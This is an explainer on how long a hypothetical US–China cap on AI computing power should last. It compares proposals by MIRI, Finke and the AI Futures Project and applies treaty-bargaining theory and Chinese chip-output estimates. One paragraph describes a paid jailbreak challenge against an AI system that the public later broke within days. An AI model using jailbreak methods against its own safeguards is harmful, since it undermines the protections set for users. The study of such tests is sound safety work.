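# How long a US–China compute cap should last: duration, expiry, renewal and withdrawal terms

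## What would a US–China compute cap limit, and which clauses decide how it ends?

A US–China compute cap would be an agreement between the two governments to limit the computing power each country may use or hold for artificial intelligence (AI). No such agreement exists, and nothing the two governments have published suggests that they are negotiating one. The idea comes mostly from researchers who fear that AI systems will soon grow too capable for people to control, and who want the two countries with most of the leading AI companies to slow down together. The two governments would have to decide how low the limit should be, how each side would check on the other, how long the cap should last and how it should end. Its length and ending matter because both countries can keep building factories and power stations while the cap is in force, and the country that has built more may be ahead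 when the cap ends.

### Why compute is a candidate for limits

"Compute" means the calculating work that goes into building and running AI. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Most attention goes to training, when large numbers of chips adjust a model's billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute.

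*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. If an H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need almost eighty years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and a thousand would need 29 days.

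The first reason to think governments could limit compute is that training a leading model takes far more than a handful of machines. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, add that the chips are expensive, specialised and made by a concentrated supply chain. Thousands of AI chips fill a building and draw a great deal of electricity, so they are harder to hide than an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick. Inspectors could look for them through sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers.

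This is a plausible case, though no pair of rival states has tried it. It depends on the supply chain staying concentrated, and Scher and colleagues warn that its bottlenecks may loosen the longer an agreement takes. There are already signs of loosening. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese firms are ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under American licence, while they try to build their own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks they are many years behind, but if they catch up, a cap would have to cover a second supply chain that American officials know much less about.

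### Runs, stocks and output

A cap could limit the size of each training run. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring official approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce these limits, they would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to reach 10²². A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule but could hardly evade the ban.

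A cap could instead apply to a country's total stock of AI chips, regardless of how their owners use them. Or the two governments could limit how many AI chips their factories make each year.

The choice greatly affects how the cap ends. A hypothetical country has one million AI chips when it signs a five-year cap. Its factories can make one million more a year, and it steadily expands them over the five years until they can make three million a year. This example ignores wear and imports. Here is where the country stands when the cap expires.

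| What the cap limits | Chips on the last day | Chips one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each training run | 11 million | 14 million |
| Total stock, held at 1 million | 1 million | 4 million |
| Output, held at 1 million a year | 6 million | 9 million |

Under the run limit, the country legally keeps buying chips and uses them for inference and small training runs. When the limit lifts, it has eleven times the chips it started with and can immediately use them all in a single training run. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips as they leave the factory, which would let a rival see the stockpile growing but would not limit its size.

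The stock limit does better on the day the cap expires. But the factories have tripled their capacity by then, and at that rate the country reaches 11 million chips 40 months later. Those factories are latent capacity, meaning things the cap does not count that could quickly become AI computing power. Power supply, empty data-centre buildings and chips in storage are also latent capacity if the negotiators leave them out of the count. A factory can make phone chips until the cap ends, and a power station is useful in any case, so a country could build both even if it would not pay for factories that stand idle for five years.

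So a stock limit, unlike a run limit, leaves the other side time to respond after it expires. In the example, this response window gives the other side a little over three years to answer the build-up before it loses its position. Leaving fewer things out of the count would lengthen the window.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether a chip counts towards the country where it is located or the country whose company uses it. The Associated Press reports in *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, carried by WPXI, that Chinese companies have been renting advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their models. Washington tightened its rules on such remote access in November 2026. A stock limit that counted only chips in China would miss the rented ones. Counting chips by user would include them, but inspectors would need to see the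 rental contracts of companies in third countries.

### The four clauses that decide the end

The *term* of a cap is how long it binds the parties. A fixed-term cap ends after a stated number of years unless the parties act to continue it. A cap of unlimited duration runs until a party withdraws or all the parties agree to end it.

A *sunset* is the automatic end of an agreement, or of one limit inside it, on a date set in advance. It is distinct from the "term" because a single limit can end before the agreement does. For example, two governments could sign a ten-year agreement in which the limit on chip stocks ends after five years but inspections continue for all ten. After year five, each side could add as many chips as it liked, but inspections would still let the other side see the buildup.

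The *renewal rule* sets who must agree to continue the cap, by when, and what happens if they do not. If both governments must approve renewal, the cap ends when either fails to act, which could happen because of a change of president or an unrelated dispute. If renewal is automatic unless one of them objects, the cap continues if neither acts. The decision date also matters, because a government that learns two years ahead that the cap will lapse can prepare, while one that learns in the final week has only whatever response window the cap's design provides.

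*Withdrawal notice* is the time between a party's announcement that it is leaving and the day its obligations end. A short notice period can undermine a long term. If the term is ten years but the notice period is ninety days, each side can count on only ninety days of restraint from the other. Under a run limit with ninety days' notice, a rival with 11 million chips is always three months away from using all of them at once. Under a stock limit with twelve months' notice, the same rival needs those twelve months plus another 40 months to fill its data centres, provided it respects the cap during the notice period.

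Negotiators may add a relaxation condition, which raises or ends the cap once the parties meet an agreed test. They can also make the thresholds adjustable. Scher and colleagues would allow changes after the agreement takes effect, under a council whose first members are the United States and China. A cap could then remain in force for decades while its limit rose too high to constrain either country.

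### Expiry, withdrawal, suspension and collapse

A cap can stop binding a country in several ways, and they give the other side very different amounts of warning.

Expiry is the most predictable way for the cap to end, because both sides know the date from the signing. It also doesn't require either side to break a promise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. But a known date also lets both sides plan for the end of the cap, including by building up latent capacity.

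Withdrawal is also lawful if the agreement allows it, but one party decides when it happens. The United States left the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 after giving notice. If a treaty has no exit clause but its nature implies a right to leave, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires at least twelve months' notice.

A party that suspends an agreement stops performing some or all of its obligations but stays in the agreement. It might bar inspectors and still claim to respect the limit on chips, and the other side would have to take that claim on trust. Suspension is attractive because performance can resume without a new negotiation, but it usually doesn't postpone the original end date.

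A collapse through violation has no set date. If one party secretly exceeds the limit, the cap has in effect ended for that party before its rival knows. A violation like this is called a breakout if its aim is a decisive lead. The Vienna Convention entitles the injured party to terminate or suspend a two-sided treaty after a material breach, but only a breach that has been discovered can be answered this way. Inspections and the choice of what to count protect against secret violations better than clauses on term and notice, which do little.

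### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The two governments now talk about AI regularly, but they have agreed on very little that would slow it down. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, they decided to hold a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

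During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent has since described the purpose as sharing testing methods and alerting each other to serious incidents while competition continues. Neither the dialogue nor the channel covers the number of chips or the size of training runs.

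Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed at that month's Shenzhen summit that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to keeping AI under human control but includes no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This oral understanding has no published term or exit clause, so either side could drop it without telling the other.

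American officials have refused anything broader. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi favour moderate safety rules (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen 2026, *Trump: Xi und ich sind für moderate KI-Regulierung*). By contrast, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for international cooperation at the United Nations in September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also repeated his call to pace frontier development, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development.

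Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, argues in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (The Indian Express) that each government sees AI as a tool of national power and will not hold back while the other goes ahead. He expects them to cooperate on crisis communication and perhaps on common testing standards. Events so far have supported his view.

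The latest news points the same way. The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using its curbs on chips and overseas computing power to suppress Chinese AI, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Military officials are making slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their countries' trade truce expires.

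## What durations have been proposed, and why do states choose fixed terms?

Three proposals for how long a compute cap should last are detailed enough to compare. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would set no end date. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, would give the parties five years to agree on the conditions for loosening the cap. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, describes a deal that achieves its aim in about ten years. The proposals differ on how long two rivals can keep such a deal and whether anyone can specify today what would make it safe to end the cap.

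### An agreement without an end date

MIRI's proposal appears in two closely related texts, a paper by Scher and colleagues and a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article XV of the website draft makes the treaty unlimited in duration. A party may leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. Arms control treaties often use this wording, but it restrains governments very little because each government judges for itself whether events are extraordinary.

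The treaty places unusual obligations on a country that gives notice of withdrawal. For the next twelve months, the country must help the treaty's inspectors certify that, once outside, it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI. It must also place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under the inspectors' control or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, the other parties may still take "Protective Actions" against it if they have credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence.

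So a country could leave the treaty, but it would have to give up its data centres. If this worked, nobody would need to worry about a surge after withdrawal, because the country would no longer have the machines for one. It is hard to imagine a great power complying, though. A government that had just declared its supreme interests to be in danger would have to spend the following year giving up machines it thinks it needs. The other parties could perhaps force a small country to comply, but if the United States or China refused, only the other would be strong enough to insist.

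Scher and colleagues want a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, that is, getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. Leaders who agree to a halt of decades can still end it early if the problem turns out to be easy, whereas those who agree to five years and find the problem hard must negotiate again with a rival who may have lost interest.

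What would count as solved? Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt:

- a strong field of alignment research that has succeeded at related problems for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a single AI development project under global monitoring, which proceeds with caution

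World leaders might add demands about unemployment, concentrated power or international stability. These demands are sensible, but they would have to be much more specific to serve as treaty language. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, and Article XV does not mention the conditions. Someone would still have to decide how many years make a track record and how many experts can dissent before there is no consensus.

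The parties to a treaty of unlimited duration can still replace it. The If Anyone Builds It draft cites the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments absorbed into the new World Trade Organization in 1994. Governments made that change because they wanted a stronger agreement, whereas a halt on AI would presumably end because some of its members wanted a weaker one.

### Five years to write the conditions

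*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses the question that MIRI leaves open. Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have capped the computing power used to train an AI system. They cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Each time they meet a condition for relaxing the cap, the limit rises a little, until it no longer matters.

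Finke looked for criteria for ending a whole treaty in a group of arms control and environmental agreements, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none. The texts mostly deal with a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Negotiators of a compute cap would therefore have very little precedent to follow.

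Finke rates seven possible tests by four criteria. *Accuracy* is whether the test tracks the real danger, even when companies with money at stake are trying to pass it. *Verifiability* is whether all sides can agree on whether someone has met it. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom a government keeps to change its mind, which matters because governments that feel trapped are more likely to cheat. *Precedent* is whether earlier treaties have successfully used something similar.

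| What loosens or ends the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Nothing agreed in advance | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| One shared global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Exit after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
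| Conditions written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. For example, a treaty with nothing agreed in advance is rated medium for precedent in the table but low in Finke's text. Still, he has good reasons for marking down the fixed time limit. An expiry date is easy to verify, but reaching it does not show that AI has become safer. Developers who are confident that the cap will lapse can spend its last years preparing to expand, and the parties may then have to amend the cap to cover those preparations. Lobbyists would also know when to apply pressure.

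Preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the most accurate criterion but is hard to measure. A council of experts could estimate the chance that unrestricted development would cause human extinction within 25 years, but a government more worried about unemployment might not accept the council's priorities. A safety test would be more concrete. Finke describes one in which Zou and colleagues paid people to make an AI system produce harmful output. In about 3,000 hours of testing, no tester succeeded on all ten cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A cap tied to the first test would have been raised because of a result that the public challenge then overturned.

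Finke ranks accuracy first among his criteria, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He recommends a fixed term, although it scores low on accuracy, because he wants to use the time to write a better test. His model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed themselves to research and left specific measures for later. AI moves much faster than ozone loss, so Finke would have the restrictions bind from the first day and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

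Under his plan, the agreement should end after five years. Before then, a new international body proposes conditions for relaxing the cap, which must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties accept the conditions, these govern the cap from then on. If they cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A party may also leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

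The plan is weakest at the five-year mark because a government that wants the cap to end can reject every set of conditions and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the conditions if unanimity looks unlikely, but this would do little to help a deal between two powers, since the cap could not continue without both countries. He gives reasons for the new body and the exit clause, but not for choosing five years over three or ten.

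### A deal with a timetable

The AI Futures Project sets its dates by asking how long a deal can survive. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues there became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 they published a sequel, *AI 2040*, which recommends what governments should do instead and is not a forecast. Its plan, called Plan A, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

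In the scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029 and temporarily stop all new training runs. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a shared limit on AI capabilities, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, the countries pause again and put those systems to work on alignment. Development towards superintelligence restarts around 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes roughly ten years of work with these expert-level systems, but the scenario's dates leave only about five.

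This is a much milder slowdown than MIRI's. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, described the aim as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues against a complete and lasting pause, which it calls Plan S, mainly because "treaties can't last forever". It says the START nuclear treaties broke down after thirty years, and that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. A new race would then begin, perhaps between governments on worse terms than today's. The summary therefore favors building superintelligence sooner, under good conditions, over building it later in a race.

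Alexander adds the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years, and concludes that a deal should do its work "within a decade or two". He also gives three reasons unrelated to treaties collapsing. First, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage, so the deal should be finished by then. Second, chips and algorithms keep improving, and after a few decades a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous system. Third, superintelligence might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and a longer deal would delay that help.

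The argument from decay is the weakest of these. Two examples are too few to show how long treaties usually last, and these two give very different figures. The START record also shows two rivals replacing one fixed-term agreement with another for a generation. Finke's survey includes more encouraging cases. No country has formally withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no end date, and only North Korea has used the exit clause of the NPT. Countries can stay in a treaty and still violate it, and Boris Yeltsin admitted as Russia's president that Moscow had violated the biological convention. But secret violations are a problem for inspectors, and a shorter term would not have made the Soviet programme easier to find.

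Some readers of Plan A think conditions for the deal could improve with time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, points out that in the scenario the deal grows more stable once reliable lie detection for humans makes cheating hard to deny. If that happened before 2040, the agreement would be growing more stable just as its timetable ran out. In the forum discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one critic suggested that by 2126 the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now, which would be a better time to restart. Another thought that heavy restrictions on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years by themselves.

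One of the authors replied that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". They also say a reader should prefer the long pause if the deal looks stable and building more capable systems early adds more danger than help, and Plan A if the deal looks fragile and those systems would be safe and useful. Their ten years therefore depend on forecasts about both politics and technology. Nobody has a good record of forecasting how long two rivals will cooperate over AI, because no rivals have done so yet.

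### Why governments set a date when they cannot foresee who will gain

Political scientists have studied fixed terms in much more ordinary agreements. In her 2001 article *Loosening the Ties That Bind*, Barbara Koremenos argues that states can commit to a deal without knowing who will do best out of it by signing for a limited time, watching how the deal works in practice, and renegotiating when they know more.

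Suppose two countries expect an agreement to produce gains worth 100 units a year and hope to split them evenly. The split might turn out to be 80 to 20, and neither knows which of them would get less. Under a treaty that fixes the terms for thirty years, the country with the smaller share receives 600 units instead of 1,500. If the treaty ends after five years and the two then restore an even split, that country receives 100 units in the first five years and 1,250 in the next twenty-five, for a total of 1,350. A cautious government might therefore refuse the thirty-year treaty but sign the five-year one.

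Renegotiation takes time and political effort, so states will not want it every year. They also need a first term long enough to tell whether poor results come from the agreement itself or from one unusual year. In Koremenos's model, states are more inclined to limit an agreement's duration and renegotiate it when they dislike risk and are very unsure how the gains will be divided, and less inclined when renegotiation takes a lot of time and effort.

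West Germany and Italy resisted an unlimited commitment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they worried about its effect on their civil nuclear industries. The negotiators settled on a term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend the treaty. By 1995 the members had seen how inspections worked, and they extended it indefinitely.

Koremenos later looked for the same pattern in a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations. Her 2005 article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* and her 2016 book *The Continent of International Law*, which covers 234 agreements, both report that finite terms are more common where states faced more uncertainty. A random sample is much better evidence than a few famous cases, although someone had to judge long afterwards how uncertain the negotiators were. The studies also don't show that finite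 treaties work better than unlimited ones would have, because this finding is only about why states choose a finite term.

A compute cap fits the model in at least one respect, because its effects are uncertain. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, and nobody knows whether a cap would preserve that lead or give China time to erase it. A government facing that uncertainty would have good reason to avoid a permanent commitment.

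Parties to a compute cap would find it harder to learn from a fixed term than the NPT's members did, who could see how inspections affected their power stations. They could count chips and data centres, but they would learn little about what systems above the limit would do, because the cap is meant to stop anyone from building them. Finke points out that a few years under restrictions would show how safety research fares while they are in force. That would help the parties set conditions for relaxing the restrictions, but it would not show who would win a race afterwards.

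What they learned could also go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what would have taken a run 243 times as large at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing power as two years of ordinary progress. MIRI would restrict research partly for this reason. Otherwise, a party could spend four years learning how the cap worked and then find that a new algorithm had changed how capable a model the cap allowed.

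Koremenos's bargain is attractive because a disappointed country gets to negotiate again. NPT members would still have had years to respond to a neighbour's nuclear programme if they had failed to agree in 1995. But if a compute cap lapses while one country has spare factories and stored chips, that country may pull ahead before the next negotiation. Learning is therefore a better reason to review the limit often than to let the whole agreement expire early. The parties could revise the permitted amount of computing power every year while inspections and the duty to keep some limit continued for twenty years.

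### Why a longer deal is easier to keep but harder to strike

James Fearon's 1998 article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* explains why states might not sign for as long as possible. Fearon divides cooperation into two stages: states bargain over which deal to make, and then each decides whether to keep it. When states expect a deal to last a long time, they are more likely to keep it but find it harder to agree on its terms.

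Take compliance. Suppose each year of a working cap is worth 3 units to a country, and that cheating would bring a single gain of 10 before the other side found out and ended the deal. Leaving aside that future gains may count for less than present ones, the country does better by complying if

3 × (expected remaining years) > 10,

which means that it must expect the deal to last more than three years and four months. If it expects only two more years, it gives up 6 units by cheating and gains 10.

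Fearon argues that the prospect of a long future, which makes promises easier to keep, also makes governments more stubborn about what they promise. Suppose Washington and Beijing prefer different versions of the cap, and each would gain 1 extra unit a year from its own version. Each side loses 3 units for every year without a deal. If the deal will last four years, getting the preferred version is worth 4 units, so a government would hold out for a little over a year at most. If the deal will last twenty years, the preferred version is worth 20 units, and a government could hold out for more than six years and still come out ahead. Both sides know this, so talks over a longer deal drag on.

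The compliance half of the argument applies poorly to AI, because the gain from cheating may not be fixed. If a successful breakout gave one country a permanent lead, a government that wanted that lead would value it above any number of peaceful years. The AI Futures Project's estimate of hidden chips adds to the problem. If a covert project needs more than a decade to succeed, a thirty-year deal gives the cheating country time to finish it, while an eight-year deal may not. In that case, a longer deal could make compliance harder.

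Commenters on Plan A also disagreed about whether countries would cheat. One said that each country could always gain power by building more capable AI than the treaty allowed, so it would have a reason to cheat even if it thought AI was very dangerous. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by cheating. A third expected both governments to be too frightened of AI to attempt a covert project. Neither government has shown any sign of being that frightened, but if they did fear losing control of what they built, cheating could gain them almost nothing or even leave them worse off, and the length of the deal would matter much less.

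The bargaining half of Fearon's argument applies better to AI, with one change. In his account, a state that delays loses the benefits of the deal in the meantime, but with AI the harm from delay could be far greater. Plan A forecasts that without an agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, about a year after the signing date in its scenario. A government that believed this could not safely hold out for six years, or even two. The threat of delay could push the two governments towards a deal only if both took the danger seriously, because a government that doubted the forecast would have no reason to hurry.

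A five-year term seems to make agreement easier to reach, because a government that accepts poor terms can renegotiate them fairly soon. This works only if the important questions are still open after five years. If either government thinks the next few years will permanently decide who leads in AI, it will fight as hard over a five-year cap as over a permanent one.

### Who would decide when the limit moves?

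Under Plan A, the two countries keep adjusting the ceiling as they learn, so they don't have to settle everything at the start. This fits the theory fairly well, but it requires them to keep agreeing, and the scenario includes little detail on how they would.

This is the main complaint in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the same forum. The essay uses an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system learn new skills after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique because they could no longer rely on tests done before release. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, the two men bargain and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one as well.

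The critic objects that this is what happens without an agreement. Treaties and constitutions normally replace such contests of strength with rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Plan A would also let each country destroy the other's AI data centres, but a country that did so would lose its own. Before accepting that, leaders would surely want to know how the two sides would resolve a dispute without using that power.

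A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well, but invited anyone with a better procedure to propose it. The co-author added that even a loose arrangement, in which countries can see each other's research and handle disputes case by case, would be better than the present race.

That may be true, but it doesn't address the critic's objection that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing, because they would be trading a diffuse risk from AI for a definite one from their greatest rival. The critic is more convincing here, since an arrangement can look too dangerous to join even if it is better than the status quo.

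The scenario has dates for the pause and the restart, but nothing in the deal would settle a disagreement if Beijing wanted to resume in 2037 and Washington wanted to wait until 2045. The critic doubts that this omission is an accident. Two parties cannot outvote each other, and neither is likely to give a third country the deciding vote. They could, however, agree on a default in advance. The more cautious government would control the pace if the ceiling stayed where it was until both agreed to raise it, while the more impatient one would control it if the ceiling rose on schedule unless both agreed to hold it down.

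## Who gains from a short term, and who from a long one?

Koremenos's case for short terms assumes that governments cannot tell in advance whom a deal will favour. With a compute cap, they can at least make an informed guess. Their positions after expiry will depend mainly on how many AI chips their factories can make by then and how fast that capacity is growing, and much less on the chips they hold when they sign. Outsiders can estimate both the capacity and its growth.

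### When Chinese output would catch up

This illustration uses invented numbers. When the two governments sign a stock limit, factories in the United States and allied countries can make 5 units of AI chips a year, growing by 40% a year. Chinese factories can make 1 unit, growing by 80% a year. Neither side may add to its stock while the cap lasts, so the figures are what the factories could make if the cap ended.

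After *t* years the two capacities are 5 × 1.4ᵗ and 1.8ᵗ. They are equal when

t = ln 5 / ln(1.8/1.4) ≈ 6.4 years.

If Chinese capacity grows by 60% a year instead, the crossing moves to about 12 years.

| Years after signature | US-aligned capacity | China, growing 80% | China, growing 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 18.9 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 145 | 357 | 110 |

If China's capacity to build compute grows 80% a year, the United States can still build faster when a five-year cap ends, but China can build more than twice as fast when a ten-year cap ends. The shorter term therefore favours the United States and the longer one favours China. The frozen stocks barely affect this. If the United States had held 10 units at signature and China 2, they would have about 155 and 359 units respectively one year after a ten-year cap ended.

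The growth rates matter more than the starting gap. China would catch up less than three years later if the starting gap were doubled to ten to one, but more than five years later if its growth were 60% a year instead of 80%. If Chinese growth dropped to 40% after year five, China would stay at 70% of American capacity. Industries often grow very fast from a small base and then slow down, so ten years of growth at 80%, a 357-fold increase, is a strong assumption.

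Who gains also depends on the kind of cap. A run limit lets both sides keep buying chips, and the American side builds up a large lead in the early years, so China's stock of chips overtakes the American one only after about nine years.

Under a stock limit, the side that builds faster when the cap expires may later fall behind. In the illustration, the American side would have made more new chips in total for about three years after a five-year cap ended, and then China would pass it. The five-year term would clearly favour the United States if AI systems could give a country a lasting advantage within those three years. Otherwise, it would only postpone China's lead.

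### How many AI chips China can make

The gap is much wider than five to one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips with the power of 23 million H100s, about 26 times as much. Even at the ends of the error ranges most favorable to Huawei, the computing power it produces is only 6% of Nvidia's.

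Other Chinese companies narrow the gap somewhat. Huawei supplied 28% of the AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, and four smaller Chinese companies supplied 19% between them, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings as homegrown computing push*. The state-run newspaper also cites an estimate that American companies supply 94% of the world market and Chinese companies 6%, or about 16 to 1. But it also reports a TrendForce forecast of five million high-end Chinese AI chips this year, which is hard to reconcile with IDC's figures. Those imply that China bought only about two million AI chips in six months, including Nvidia's, so the two firms are probably counting different things.

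China's most urgent shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. The US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. By Epoch AI's estimate, about a third of Huawei's 2026 processors use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, half use a slower kind of memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

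CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is about to start limited production of an advanced type of HBM even though only 20% to 30% of what it makes is usable, compared with around 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix, according to two unnamed people in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. Epoch AI's model has CXMT devoting 30,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month to HBM by the end of the year, which may be too many. But Huawei already sells a card with what it calls its own HBM and will not name the manufacturer, so there may be a supplier that outsiders don't know about.

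Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, will take China longer to master. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep them out of China. As a result, SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects this gap to last through 2030. Analysts think China needs at least ten years to match today's EUV machines, and the most pessimistic say fifty, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting.

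Chinese chipmakers plan to make up for this with volume, raising their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to 聯合新聞網. That would require growth of about 75% a year, close to the fast case in the illustration. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes an intermediate goal of 100,000 a month after two years. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, made a more conservative estimate of 45,000 a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, or growth of about 33% a year. A negotiator estimating when China would catch up would arrive at very different dates depending on which growth rate they used.

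More memory alone would not close the gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia. Counting only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 to 1. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 to 1, but Nvidia's better chips get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap is still about 100 to 1.

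If China starts from the real 26-fold gap and its output grows by 80% a year while Nvidia's grows by 40%, the formula shows China catching up after 13 years. Even this is optimistic for China, because Nvidia is growing much faster than 40%. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to reach nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which means doubling every year. As long as that continues, China falls further behind even if its own output grows by 80% a year.

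Nvidia cannot double its output forever, so assumptions that favour China more are also worth testing. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. If Nvidia's output stayed flat from 2028 to 2030, then grew by 40% a year while Huawei's grew by 80%, Huawei's output would match Nvidia's in about 2037 or 2038. A five-year cap signed in 2027 would expire well before then, and a ten-year cap would expire at about that time.

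### Power, buildings and stored parts

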